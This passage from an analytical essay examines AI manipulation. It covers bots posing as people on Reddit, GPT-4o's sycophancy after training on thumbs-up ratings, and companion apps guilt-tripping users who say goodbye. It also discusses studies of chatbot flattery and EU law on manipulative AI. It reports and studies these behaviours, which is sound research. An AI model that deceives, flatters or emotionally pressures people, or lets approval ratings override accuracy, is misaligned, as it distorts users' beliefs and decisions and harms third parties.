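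The bots also posed as people, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The forum's moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation" in a post quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit considered legal action, and that the university said it was investigating and would not publish the results.

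The attempt to persuade was open, since the forum exists for that purpose, and some of the arguments may have been good. But users did not know that a machine was writing or that the conversation was an experiment. When a writer appeals to their experience as a survivor, that experience is part of the evidence, and here it was false. The case therefore counts as manipulation on the hidden-influence, ulterior-motive and trickery accounts.

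Google DeepMind's researchers also misled people, by telling them about campaign groups and supplements that did not exist. But their participants had joined a study and learned the truth before they left, while the Reddit users were given no chance to refuse. The harm also extends to people who never read the bots' comments, because members of a forum for honest disagreement now have reason to doubt that they are talking to a person.

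### What a person would think with more information and time

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), the philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes judging AI by its effects on people's beliefs and behaviour, whatever its tactics or purpose. His standard is what a person would endorse in "semi-ideal conditions", where she has seen all the publicly available information relevant to a question or choice and has had enough time to think about it, given its difficulty. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse in these conditions, and manipulative if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse in them.

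Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40% chance that a new tax will reduce pollution, but would settle on 60% if she had full information and time. A chatbot that raises her estimate to 70% has brought her closer to that figure, from 20 points away to 10. A chatbot that raises it to 85% has moved her further away, to 25 points, so it has deceived her, even if everything it told her was true.

Tarsney's definition has three attractions. It covers true but misleading statements, as when a politician says that some people may pay more tax under a plan that raises everyone's taxes. It does not require anyone to establish what software believes or intends. Klenk sees that requirement as a difficulty for trickery accounts when the AI is more than a fraudster's tool. Finally, the definition uses the person's own judgment under semi-ideal conditions as the standard, so no company or regulator has to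 decide what she ought to think. Those conditions do not assume that she reasons well, and researchers could put people in something close to them.

The definition gives sensible results for many of the conspiracy conversations, because it counts arguments for a false theory as objectionable and arguments against it as acceptable, even if the techniques are identical. Applying it to the Gemini experiments would require one more measurement, because Akbulut and colleagues recorded people's views before and after the conversation but not what those people would have thought with full information. For the invented funds and supplements, the researchers could have estimated this fairly easily by showing another group all the cards for both sides and giving them plenty of time.

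Tarsney's definition works less well for someone who would still believe a conspiracy theory about an assassination after reading all the evidence. Under the definition, a chatbot that talks her out of the theory with accurate facts has deceived her, because it has moved her away from what she would believe in semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney could reply that any other standard lets someone else decide which beliefs are rational. That is a real danger, but it seems wrong to call this conversation deceptive.

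The definition also leaves out how a chatbot gets its result. Suppose a chatbot makes a man feel guilty until he phones his mother, a choice he would have endorsed if he had thought about it. He has no false beliefs either, so nothing is wrong under Tarsney's definition. Many people would still object to the guilt trip, as Noggle did in the case of the friend who manipulates a woman into staying away from an abusive partner. Tarsney deliberately judges the outcome and not the process, so his test cannot replace one for manipulative tactics.

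In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Berger (2026) makes a different objection to definitions based on behaviour, which is that they put simple, fairly harmless errors in the same category as strategic deception by a system that represents the truth and acts to keep someone from it. Berger would reserve "strategic deception" for systems with states that work like beliefs and desires, including something like a desire that the person be misled. This distinction matters to someone trying to predict what a system will do next, but it matters less to the person misled, whom Tarsney's definition is meant to protect.

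Tarsney acknowledges that measuring the effect of even one model in this way would take thousands of hours of people's time. He therefore proposes that other AI systems check statements and add missing context. Smith and colleagues' interface is a small working example of this. Tarsney also proposes that AI-generated content come with a record of the model, its instructions and its original output. Publishing the instructions would have revealed Gemini's hidden goal to both groups who talked to it.

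Tarsney also expects such defences to have an advantage, because it should be easier to lead people towards what they would believe on reflection than away from it. Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage of this kind in how much beliefs changed on average. But corrections did reverse the effect of false arguments, as a defensive system must, though this only helps people who see the correction.

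### When every conversation is fair

Suppose a chatbot says openly that it is arguing for a policy, makes only accurate claims at a pace people can follow, and brings each user closer to what she would think with full information. This is rational persuasion and also passes Tarsney's test, but it can still be one-sided. The woman who moves from 40% to 60% on the pollution tax may hear nothing about its effect on poor families, which she might have thought more important. Someone applying Tarsney's definition could detect this, but only if they thought to compare her views on that question too.

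The scale of AI persuasion adds to the problem. Tarsney points out that societies tolerate a lot of selective truth from advertisers and politicians because people expect it and nobody is vastly better at it than everyone else. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group. If only one party had such a system during a campaign, that party could win over more voters than an opponent with a better case, without misleading anyone.

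Giving both parties the same system would not entirely solve this. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models will argue for, and so gain power over every contest that depends on the models. This is another form of Benn and Lazar's structural objection.

There are reasons to expect less harm, or even some benefit. Cheap, skilful advocacy could help a small charity compete with a wealthy lobby. Much existing political advertising is misleading, so accurate chatbots could leave voters better informed. Few people outside a paid study are likely to spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot.

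But political arguments can also influence people who did not seek them out. Hundreds of millions of people encounter AI-generated content every day, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and recent studies suggest that a chatbot becomes more persuasive as people spend more time with it and their conversations become more personal. Since the effect of a single conversation largely fades within months, the companies with the most influence may be those whose chatbots people already talk to every day for other reasons.

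## Chatbots that agree with their users

A chatbot that flatters its user can leave her more convinced of what she already thought, whereas one that argues a case tries to change her mind. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with its users or praise them more than they deserve. The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. As well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

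### How approval turns into flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. After a model has learned from examples of good answers, OpenAI trains it further by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several measures, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

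Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her business plan. A candid answer scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If accuracy makes up three-quarters of the total, the candid answer wins by 7 to 6, but if accuracy and approval count equally, the flattering answer wins by the same margin. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes a similar shift. It believes that the April changes together weakened the influence of the main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably added to the effect.

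The checks before release had the same weakness. The few users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. Its guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy.

### Do newer models flatter less?

How often chatbots flatter users depends on the kind of flattery. Simple tests check whether a model accepts a false premise or abandons a correct answer when the user objects. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), 22 of 24 failure rates on such tests were at or near zero for recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper treats this as a sign that the tests have become too easy.

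Models do worse on social sycophancy, which means affirming the user, including their actions and self-image. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. The Decoder describes one poster who had left rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

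Those 11 models are now fairly old, and later comparisons show no steady trend. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no increase in sycophancy over time. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its Claude models. Newer models seem much less likely to give in to users on factual questions, but there is less evidence that they have stopped taking the user's side.

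### What agreement does to judgment

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments on how agreement affects people. In the first two, 1,605 Americans imagined being in a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past over eight exchanges with a chatbot that either took their side or did not.

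People who received support felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. After a supportive reply, 50% of people apologised or admitted fault in messages to the other person, compared with 75% after a critical one.

Participants still rated the supportive replies as better, and in the first and third experiments they were 13% more willing to return for similar advice. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the AI less, but its support affected their judgment just as much.

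Cheng and colleagues compared agreeing replies with disapproving ones, and left out neutral replies because people tended to read them as agreement. Nobody established who had been right in the real conflicts, so the critical chatbot may have persuaded some people to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. The experiments show that a chatbot's verdict influences people, but not that an agreeable chatbot leaves them worse off than no chatbot.

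Conlon and Schwardmann did include people who used no chatbot. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger, after saying which way they were leaning. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, users who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 of a standard deviation closer together than people who had not chatted. If the chatbot had entrenched their views, they should have ended up further apart, as 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted.

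A version instructed to flatter more did less to bring people closer together, but it did not drive them further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it, while still learning from the facts in the replies. This is plausible for an investment, where a chatbot can supply facts the user lacks. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account, and the supportive replies in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. Both sets of results may therefore hold, but for different kinds of advice.

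There is less evidence about lasting reliance. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* links students' impressions of a sycophantic AI tutor to greater dependence on it and less autonomy. But this is only a correlation, which may arise because students who already depend on a tutor see it differently.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments cannot show how often such problems arise in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

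Their example of disempowerment is a woman deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when those are not her real priorities, or draft a public comment that fails to express her view. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if a person needs it to perceive the world accurately or to judge and act by their values, so replacing celestial navigation with GPS does not count.

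A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for disempowerment rather than actual disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the potential in the rest from none to severe. More than 95% of its grades on a test set were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Anthropic gives the following approximate rates.

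| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

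Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in which it could severely distort someone's beliefs. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Flattery was the most common way Claude could distort beliefs. For example, it answered some users' claims of persecution with "CONFIRMED". It rarely invented information outright.

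Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had made judgments or taken actions at odds with their values, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. People who leave ratings may not be typical, but the pattern fits OpenAI's experience that users' approval is a poor guide to whether advice is good.

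Training does not have to rely on users' approval alone. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had built to score answers during training, favouring those that were helpful, honest and harmless. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Selecting answers this way neither increased nor reduced such replies by much.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

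Companion apps offer friendship or romance with an artificial character. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases inside the app, so they gain when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six apps responded when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a farewell, 200 times for each app. Five of the apps used an emotional tactic to keep the user there in 37% of their replies to the farewell, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

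The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each received one of six replies and could leave or continue. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent | Intention to give up the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
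| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| The companion has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| It protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| It says that it exists only for the user and needs her | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. In a sample of those who wrote back, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. In a separate experiment, participants rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The promise of one more thing kept people longest, but it did not make them more inclined to give up the app.

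These replies are manipulative, but the hidden-influence account has difficulty explaining why, as it did with the father's guilt trip, because the user can see them all. A companion that pleads with the user not to go pressures her by making leaving feel unkind, and it gives her a false reason to stay by claiming to need her. The promise of one more thing could be honest if the companion had something to say, but in the experiment people received it whatever they had been talking about, and it worked by making them curious.

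Dependence can also develop without any of these tactics. Suppose a widower talks to a companion chatbot every evening. It is kind to him, as he asked, reminds him that it is software, and wishes him good night when he says goodbye. After a year he relies on it and sees his friends less. He knows what it is and why the company offers it, and it has neither misled nor pressured him. It would be hard to call this manipulation unless the company had made the chatbot kind merely to keep him paying.

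He may still be worse off. If he loses touch with his friends, they may be hard to replace, and the company can change or withdraw the companion whenever it likes. De Freitas and colleagues note that users of Replika, another companion app, reported something like grief when the company removed erotic roleplay.

It is still uncertain how common such harm is. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companions, distinguishes the emotional reliance that researchers have measured in some heavy users from the dangers they infer from companies' incentives. The Claude study found severe reliance in about one in 2,500 conversations. Roughly a quarter of people with moderate or severe reliance had no working human support, so without a chatbot some of them may have had nobody to turn to.

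### Is flattery manipulation after all?

A user quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, described the model's unearned praise as manipulation. There is a good argument for this view. A woman who is told that her weak business plan is brilliant comes away with a false belief and undeserved pride. She can see the praise but cannot tell that almost any plan would have received it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described chatbots that merely echoed their views as "objective" or "fair".

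Flattery may also keep people talking. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, cites research by Moore and colleagues which found that conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. That finding is a correlation, however, and flattery does not always help a company keep its users. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants enjoyed the more flattering version less and were somewhat less willing to use it again.

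One reply to the charge of manipulation is that users ask for what they get. Anthropic says that the users in its study "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask questions such as "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?" and usually accept the answers. This is a good defence when someone asks for encouragement before a job interview and gets it, but it is much weaker when someone asks whether she was wrong, because she has asked for a judgment and may get agreement presented as one.

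Another reply is that training can create an incentive to flatter without anyone intending it. OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, so on Noggle's trickery account the company was not trying to give users beliefs it considered false. Klenk's indifference account fits the thumbs-up measure well, because that measure rewards whatever people like, whether or not the answer gives them good reasons. It fits the training as a whole less well, because other measures rewarded correct answers.

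In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It withdrew the update within days and could call the flattery a mistake. If a company measured the same behaviour today and kept it because it made users return, it would be hard to deny that this was manipulation. The harm could be the same in either case, since a user could lose her savings on a business plan the chatbot had praised.

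### Consent and regret

Some users in the Claude study sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted, and regretted it afterwards. Their remarks included "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users had asked for the words and chosen to send them. Their consent makes it harder to say that anyone wronged them, but it does not guarantee that the messages expressed what they wanted to say. Their regret is some evidence of harm by their own standards, though a person may also regret a message only because it got a bad response.

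Regret is a poor guide to whether users hold false beliefs, because people cannot regret a belief as false until they have given it up. Some users who adopted conspiracy theories appeared to act on them, for example by cancelling subscriptions or ending relationships, and most of these users kept believing them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with messages users wish they had not sent, but a user who is happy with a false belief would still report being satisfied.

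The user's consent also does not cover harm to other people. When a chatbot persuades someone that he has nothing to apologise for, some of the harm falls on the person who was owed the apology and had no part in the conversation.

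## The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that manipulate people into decisions likely to cause significant harm to themselves or others. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission originally proposed banning only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques.

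### What an authority has to prove

The ban applies only if four conditions hold together.

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
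4. The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets each condition. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that each case needs its own assessment.

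Subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice and sounds masked by other sounds. The Commission also lists "misdirection", which means drawing attention to one thing so that the user misses another. Many shopping sites do something similar, so the ban's other conditions have to keep it from covering them all.

The Act does not define "purposefully manipulative". The Commission takes it to mean techniques that are designed to influence behaviour, or objectively aim to, in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. This leaves open when influence undermines autonomy, so it does not resolve the philosophers' dispute about manipulation. However, the Commission's guidelines include influence that people notice but cannot control or resist, which makes the legal concept wider than the hidden-influence account. It could cover a companion app that pleads with its user not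 to leave.

The ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. According to the guidelines, a system may learn such techniques from its training data, or because they earn good ratings from people. The guidelines cite the 2023 paper on AI manipulation by Carroll, Chan and colleagues on this point. They exclude "merely incidental" behaviour, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. This exclusion is close to Klenk's distinction between accidental and non-accidental influence, but an authority can check whether the provider took precautions.

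Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people. A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to swindle someone is a clear case. A chatbot's ordinary factual errors usually don't count as deceptive techniques if the provider has warned users about them, built in safeguards, and kept the system away from sensitive uses such as health and elections.

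The Commission borrows its test for the third condition from consumer law. An authority only has to show that the technique is likely to distort the decisions of an average member of the group it affects, not that anyone actually decided differently because of the system. If the manipulation is highly personalised, the authority can consider a particular individual instead. This approach partly answers Benn and Lazar's worry about influence that leaves no identifiable victim.

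Under the guidelines, a person making an informed decision should understand her options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect her behaviour. Hardly anyone who uses a recommendation feed knows how it might affect them. Taken literally, this standard would make almost every user uninformed, so the ban's reach depends heavily on whether the system "appreciably" impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision.

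Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. It can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally do not count as significant. In its guidelines, the Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and places it outside the ban because the health benefits outweigh the discomfort. Susser and colleagues would say that secretly steering a person towards better health still wrongs them, but Article 5(1)(a) does not ban a technique for that wrong alone.

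Harm that is trivial to each person does not become significant because it affects many people. The Commission counts scale as a factor but says the effects on individuals should always be material and significant. A system that wasted a few minutes of each of 50 million people's time would therefore probably be lawful, although together they would lose several million hours.

### Exploiting vulnerabilities

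A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but no particular technique, so it can apply to entirely open influence. One example in the guidelines is a game that studies how each child plays and hands out personalised, unpredictable rewards to make playing compulsive. Another is software that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans.

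The ban covers only a short list of vulnerabilities. An advertiser who used AI to exploit a fourteen-year-old's feeling of failure could fall under it because of her age, if significant harm was likely. An adult with the same feeling would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a). The Commission specifically excludes loneliness, reasoning that anyone can be lonely, even though it makes some users of companion apps easy to exploit.

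### A default, a tracker and a chatbot

Three influences described earlier show how much the conditions exclude.

| Condition | Disclosed pension default | Required fitness tracker | Agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Banned technique | No | No | Arguable |
| Material distortion of behaviour | Unlikely | Unlikely | Arguable |
| Significant harm | Unlikely | Not shown | Only in serious cases |

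The pension default does not meet the first condition, because an employer can set it with a paper form. If the employer used AI to choose a default for each employee, the scheme would still not meet the second condition, as long as the enrolment letter explained what the software was doing and why. It would probably not meet the fourth either, since employees can opt out and most would end up with slightly larger savings.

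A fitness tracker might contain software that counts as AI, but students walk because their grade depends on it, and the university tells them so. This pressure involves none of the three techniques. Giving six-year-olds activity watches could in principle fall under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, but an authority would have to show that the watches exploited the children's age and were likely to harm them significantly. Frischmann and Selinger fear that children will come to accept constant monitoring, which would be very hard to present as harm of that kind.

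The agreeable chatbot comes closest to meeting the ban's four conditions. The guidelines describe training that rewards users' approval as one route to manipulation, and false praise could count as deceptive. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that agreement makes people less willing to apologise, which may be a material distortion of their behaviour. But a missing apology is not significant harm in the Act's sense, so the usual case fails the fourth condition. A chatbot that confirmed a user's delusions until he hurt someone could meet all four, unless the provider had taken reasonable precautions or could not have foreseen the danger.

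The case of the widower who slowly loses touch with his friends is harder to classify. The Commission excludes from the ban a companion app whose humanlike design merely makes it more engaging, but includes one that makes users emotionally dependent and risks harm such as suicidal behaviour. The widower's app has made him dependent, but only through kindness, which an authority would struggle to call a manipulative technique.

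### The ban in December 2026

National authorities enforce the ban, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. There seems to have been no fine or court ruling for manipulation under Article 5(1)(a) by early December 2026. The Danish regulator has finished its first inspections for banned AI practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). The first big test of enforcement concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations, rather than manipulation, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test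 over lab incidents* (2026).

The EU has also amended the Act. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June. The amendments added a ninth banned practice, effective 2 December, to the eight listed in 2024. It covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

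According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), a provider breaks the new ban if producing the prohibited material is the system's purpose, or if it is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. An investigator can test this by asking the system for a picture. Unlike the ban on manipulative techniques, the new ban does not require anyone to show that the system impaired a person's judgment, or what that person would otherwise have decided.

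Chatbots also face EU rules outside the AI Act. In August 2026 ChatGPT became the first chatbot on the EU's list of digital services under closer legal scrutiny, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The Digital Services Act requires the largest services to assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious damage to users' mental well-being. That duty could apply to an agreeable chatbot whether or not its flattery counts as manipulation.

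### Manipulation as a danger of powerful models

The EU uses the concept differently in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers can choose to follow the code to show that they are meeting their duties under the Act. The code names four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

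This definition covers power over populations, which Article 5(1)(a) mostly misses. It also includes persuasion, so it could apply to a model that persuades people by presenting many facts, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But it defines "manipulation" much more loosely. That matters less in a code that asks developers to study and reduce a risk than it would in a ban enforced by fines.

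The leading AI companies differ on whether their safety frameworks should cover manipulation. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably be expected. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as one of four dangers, but the April 2025 version dropped it and left the problem to rules on how its models behave and how customers may use them, including limits on political campaigning. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's framework set thresholds for weapons and for automating AI research but none for persuasion.

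OpenAI's 2025 framework covers severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A test for harm on this scale may help a company decide whether a model is safe to release, but it is almost no use for assessing a chatbot that makes millions of people slightly worse at admitting fault.

### The case for a narrow ban

There are good reasons to keep a legal ban narrow. An accused company needs to know what it did wrong, and an authority needs something it can prove. If a woman has lost the habit of thinking before she agrees to contracts, there may be no date when this happened and no single company that caused it. A law against every influence that shapes people's preferences would also cover novels, sermons, election campaigns and the gym teacher who gets children to enjoy running. Officials would have to decide which of these to permit,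 which would give them a lot of influence over people's preferences. The Commission similarly says that authorities should interpret the Act's bans narrowly, because the bans interfere most with other people's freedom and carry the highest fines.

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated, because manipulators fail to respect people's capacity to choose and often understand people's interests less well than those people do. He is more cautious about a general legal right, which could be vague and cover too much, and he notes that the law does not forbid all lies or all cruelty. In earlier work he therefore suggested starting with particular practices, and treating the worst manipulation as a form of theft. A company that hides a fee or traps a customer in a subscription takes her money without her real agreement.

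The comparison with theft makes the wrong easy to prove when someone has lost money. It works less well for beliefs and relationships, since a chatbot that assures a man he was right to shout at his sister hasn't stolen anything from him.

These arguments support a narrow concept of manipulation better than they support the Act's requirement of significant harm. Requiring a specific technique protects teachers and campaigners, whose methods are mostly open. The harm requirement also protects companies that use such a technique but cause each person only a small loss. A very large fine may justify this extra protection, but a smaller penalty would not need it.

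### Unfair practices

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a consumer law, already works without such a threshold. Under it, a practice can be unlawful if it is likely to distort an average consumer's decision, even if the harm is small. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can call a practice unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Many small losses can add up to a substantial injury, and the test does not mention manipulation or intent. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's claims that it had signed people up to Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult, as in the "roach motel" pattern. The obstacles to cancelling were in plain sight.

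On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing its directive with a Digital Fairness Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would forbid traders from running online interfaces likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A blacklist would name designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could extend it without new legislation. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported that a leaked draft listed ten such designs. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some cross-border violations.

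The phrase "or otherwise" would let an authority act against a distorting design without first deciding whether it was manipulative. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out a clarification that continuing to use a service would count as a transactional decision. A companion app that makes its user feel guilty for saying goodbye could then break the law by keeping her for a few more minutes, even if she spent nothing. The proposal also recognises that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances as well as her age or disability.

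Its rule on targeted advertising is narrower. Traders could not use profiling to target people they knew with reasonable certainty to be minors, or to target anyone on the basis of sensitive data such as health records. That would protect the unhappy fourteen-year-old in most cases. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertisements that exploit vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the article on advertising does not include it. An adult targeted during a bad week at work may therefore have to rely on the general rules.

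The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only a year after coming into force. The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers each year, including the value of lost time. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it still leaves too much of the work to users. Her organisation, European Digital Rights, campaigns against business models that depend on collecting data.

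Even a strong unfairness rule would protect people only as consumers. It would not cover a university that grades students on their step counts, and it has little to do with a chatbot that argues for a tax. It also would not address a contract page that is clear, fair and quick if the only harm is that people get used to clicking to agree.

### Duties of loyalty

Another approach is to regulate the relationship between a company and its users. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a duty of loyalty, which would forbid companies from using data or designing products in ways that go against the best interests of people who trust them.

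A duty of loyalty suits services that people rely on for guidance. A navigation company would break this duty if it sent a driver down a slower road to collect traffic data, whether or not the driver could have found out. A chatbot company might also break it if the company knew that flattery harmed its users' decisions but kept the flattery because users came back for it. The duty could also help the widower, since a loyal companion might encourage him to see his friends.

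A duty of loyalty requires somebody to decide what is in the user's best interests. He might prefer to spend his time with the companion, and a court that overruled him would be imposing its own view of a good life. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that managers already owe duties to shareholders, who profit from the conduct that loyalty to users would forbid. They also doubt that the approach would do much about the power of the largest platforms. Loyalty to a user also does not help the person he has wronged.

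### Friction in design

Frischmann's main proposal is to restore some of the effort that designers have removed. He calls this friction in design, meaning delays, prompts and limits that give people a chance to think before they act. In a 2023 article, he and Susan Benesch argued that American governments could require it much as they regulate the time, place and manner of a demonstration, without judging what anyone says. WhatsApp voluntarily introduced this kind of friction when it limited how many chats could receive a forwarded message at once, whether or not the message was true.

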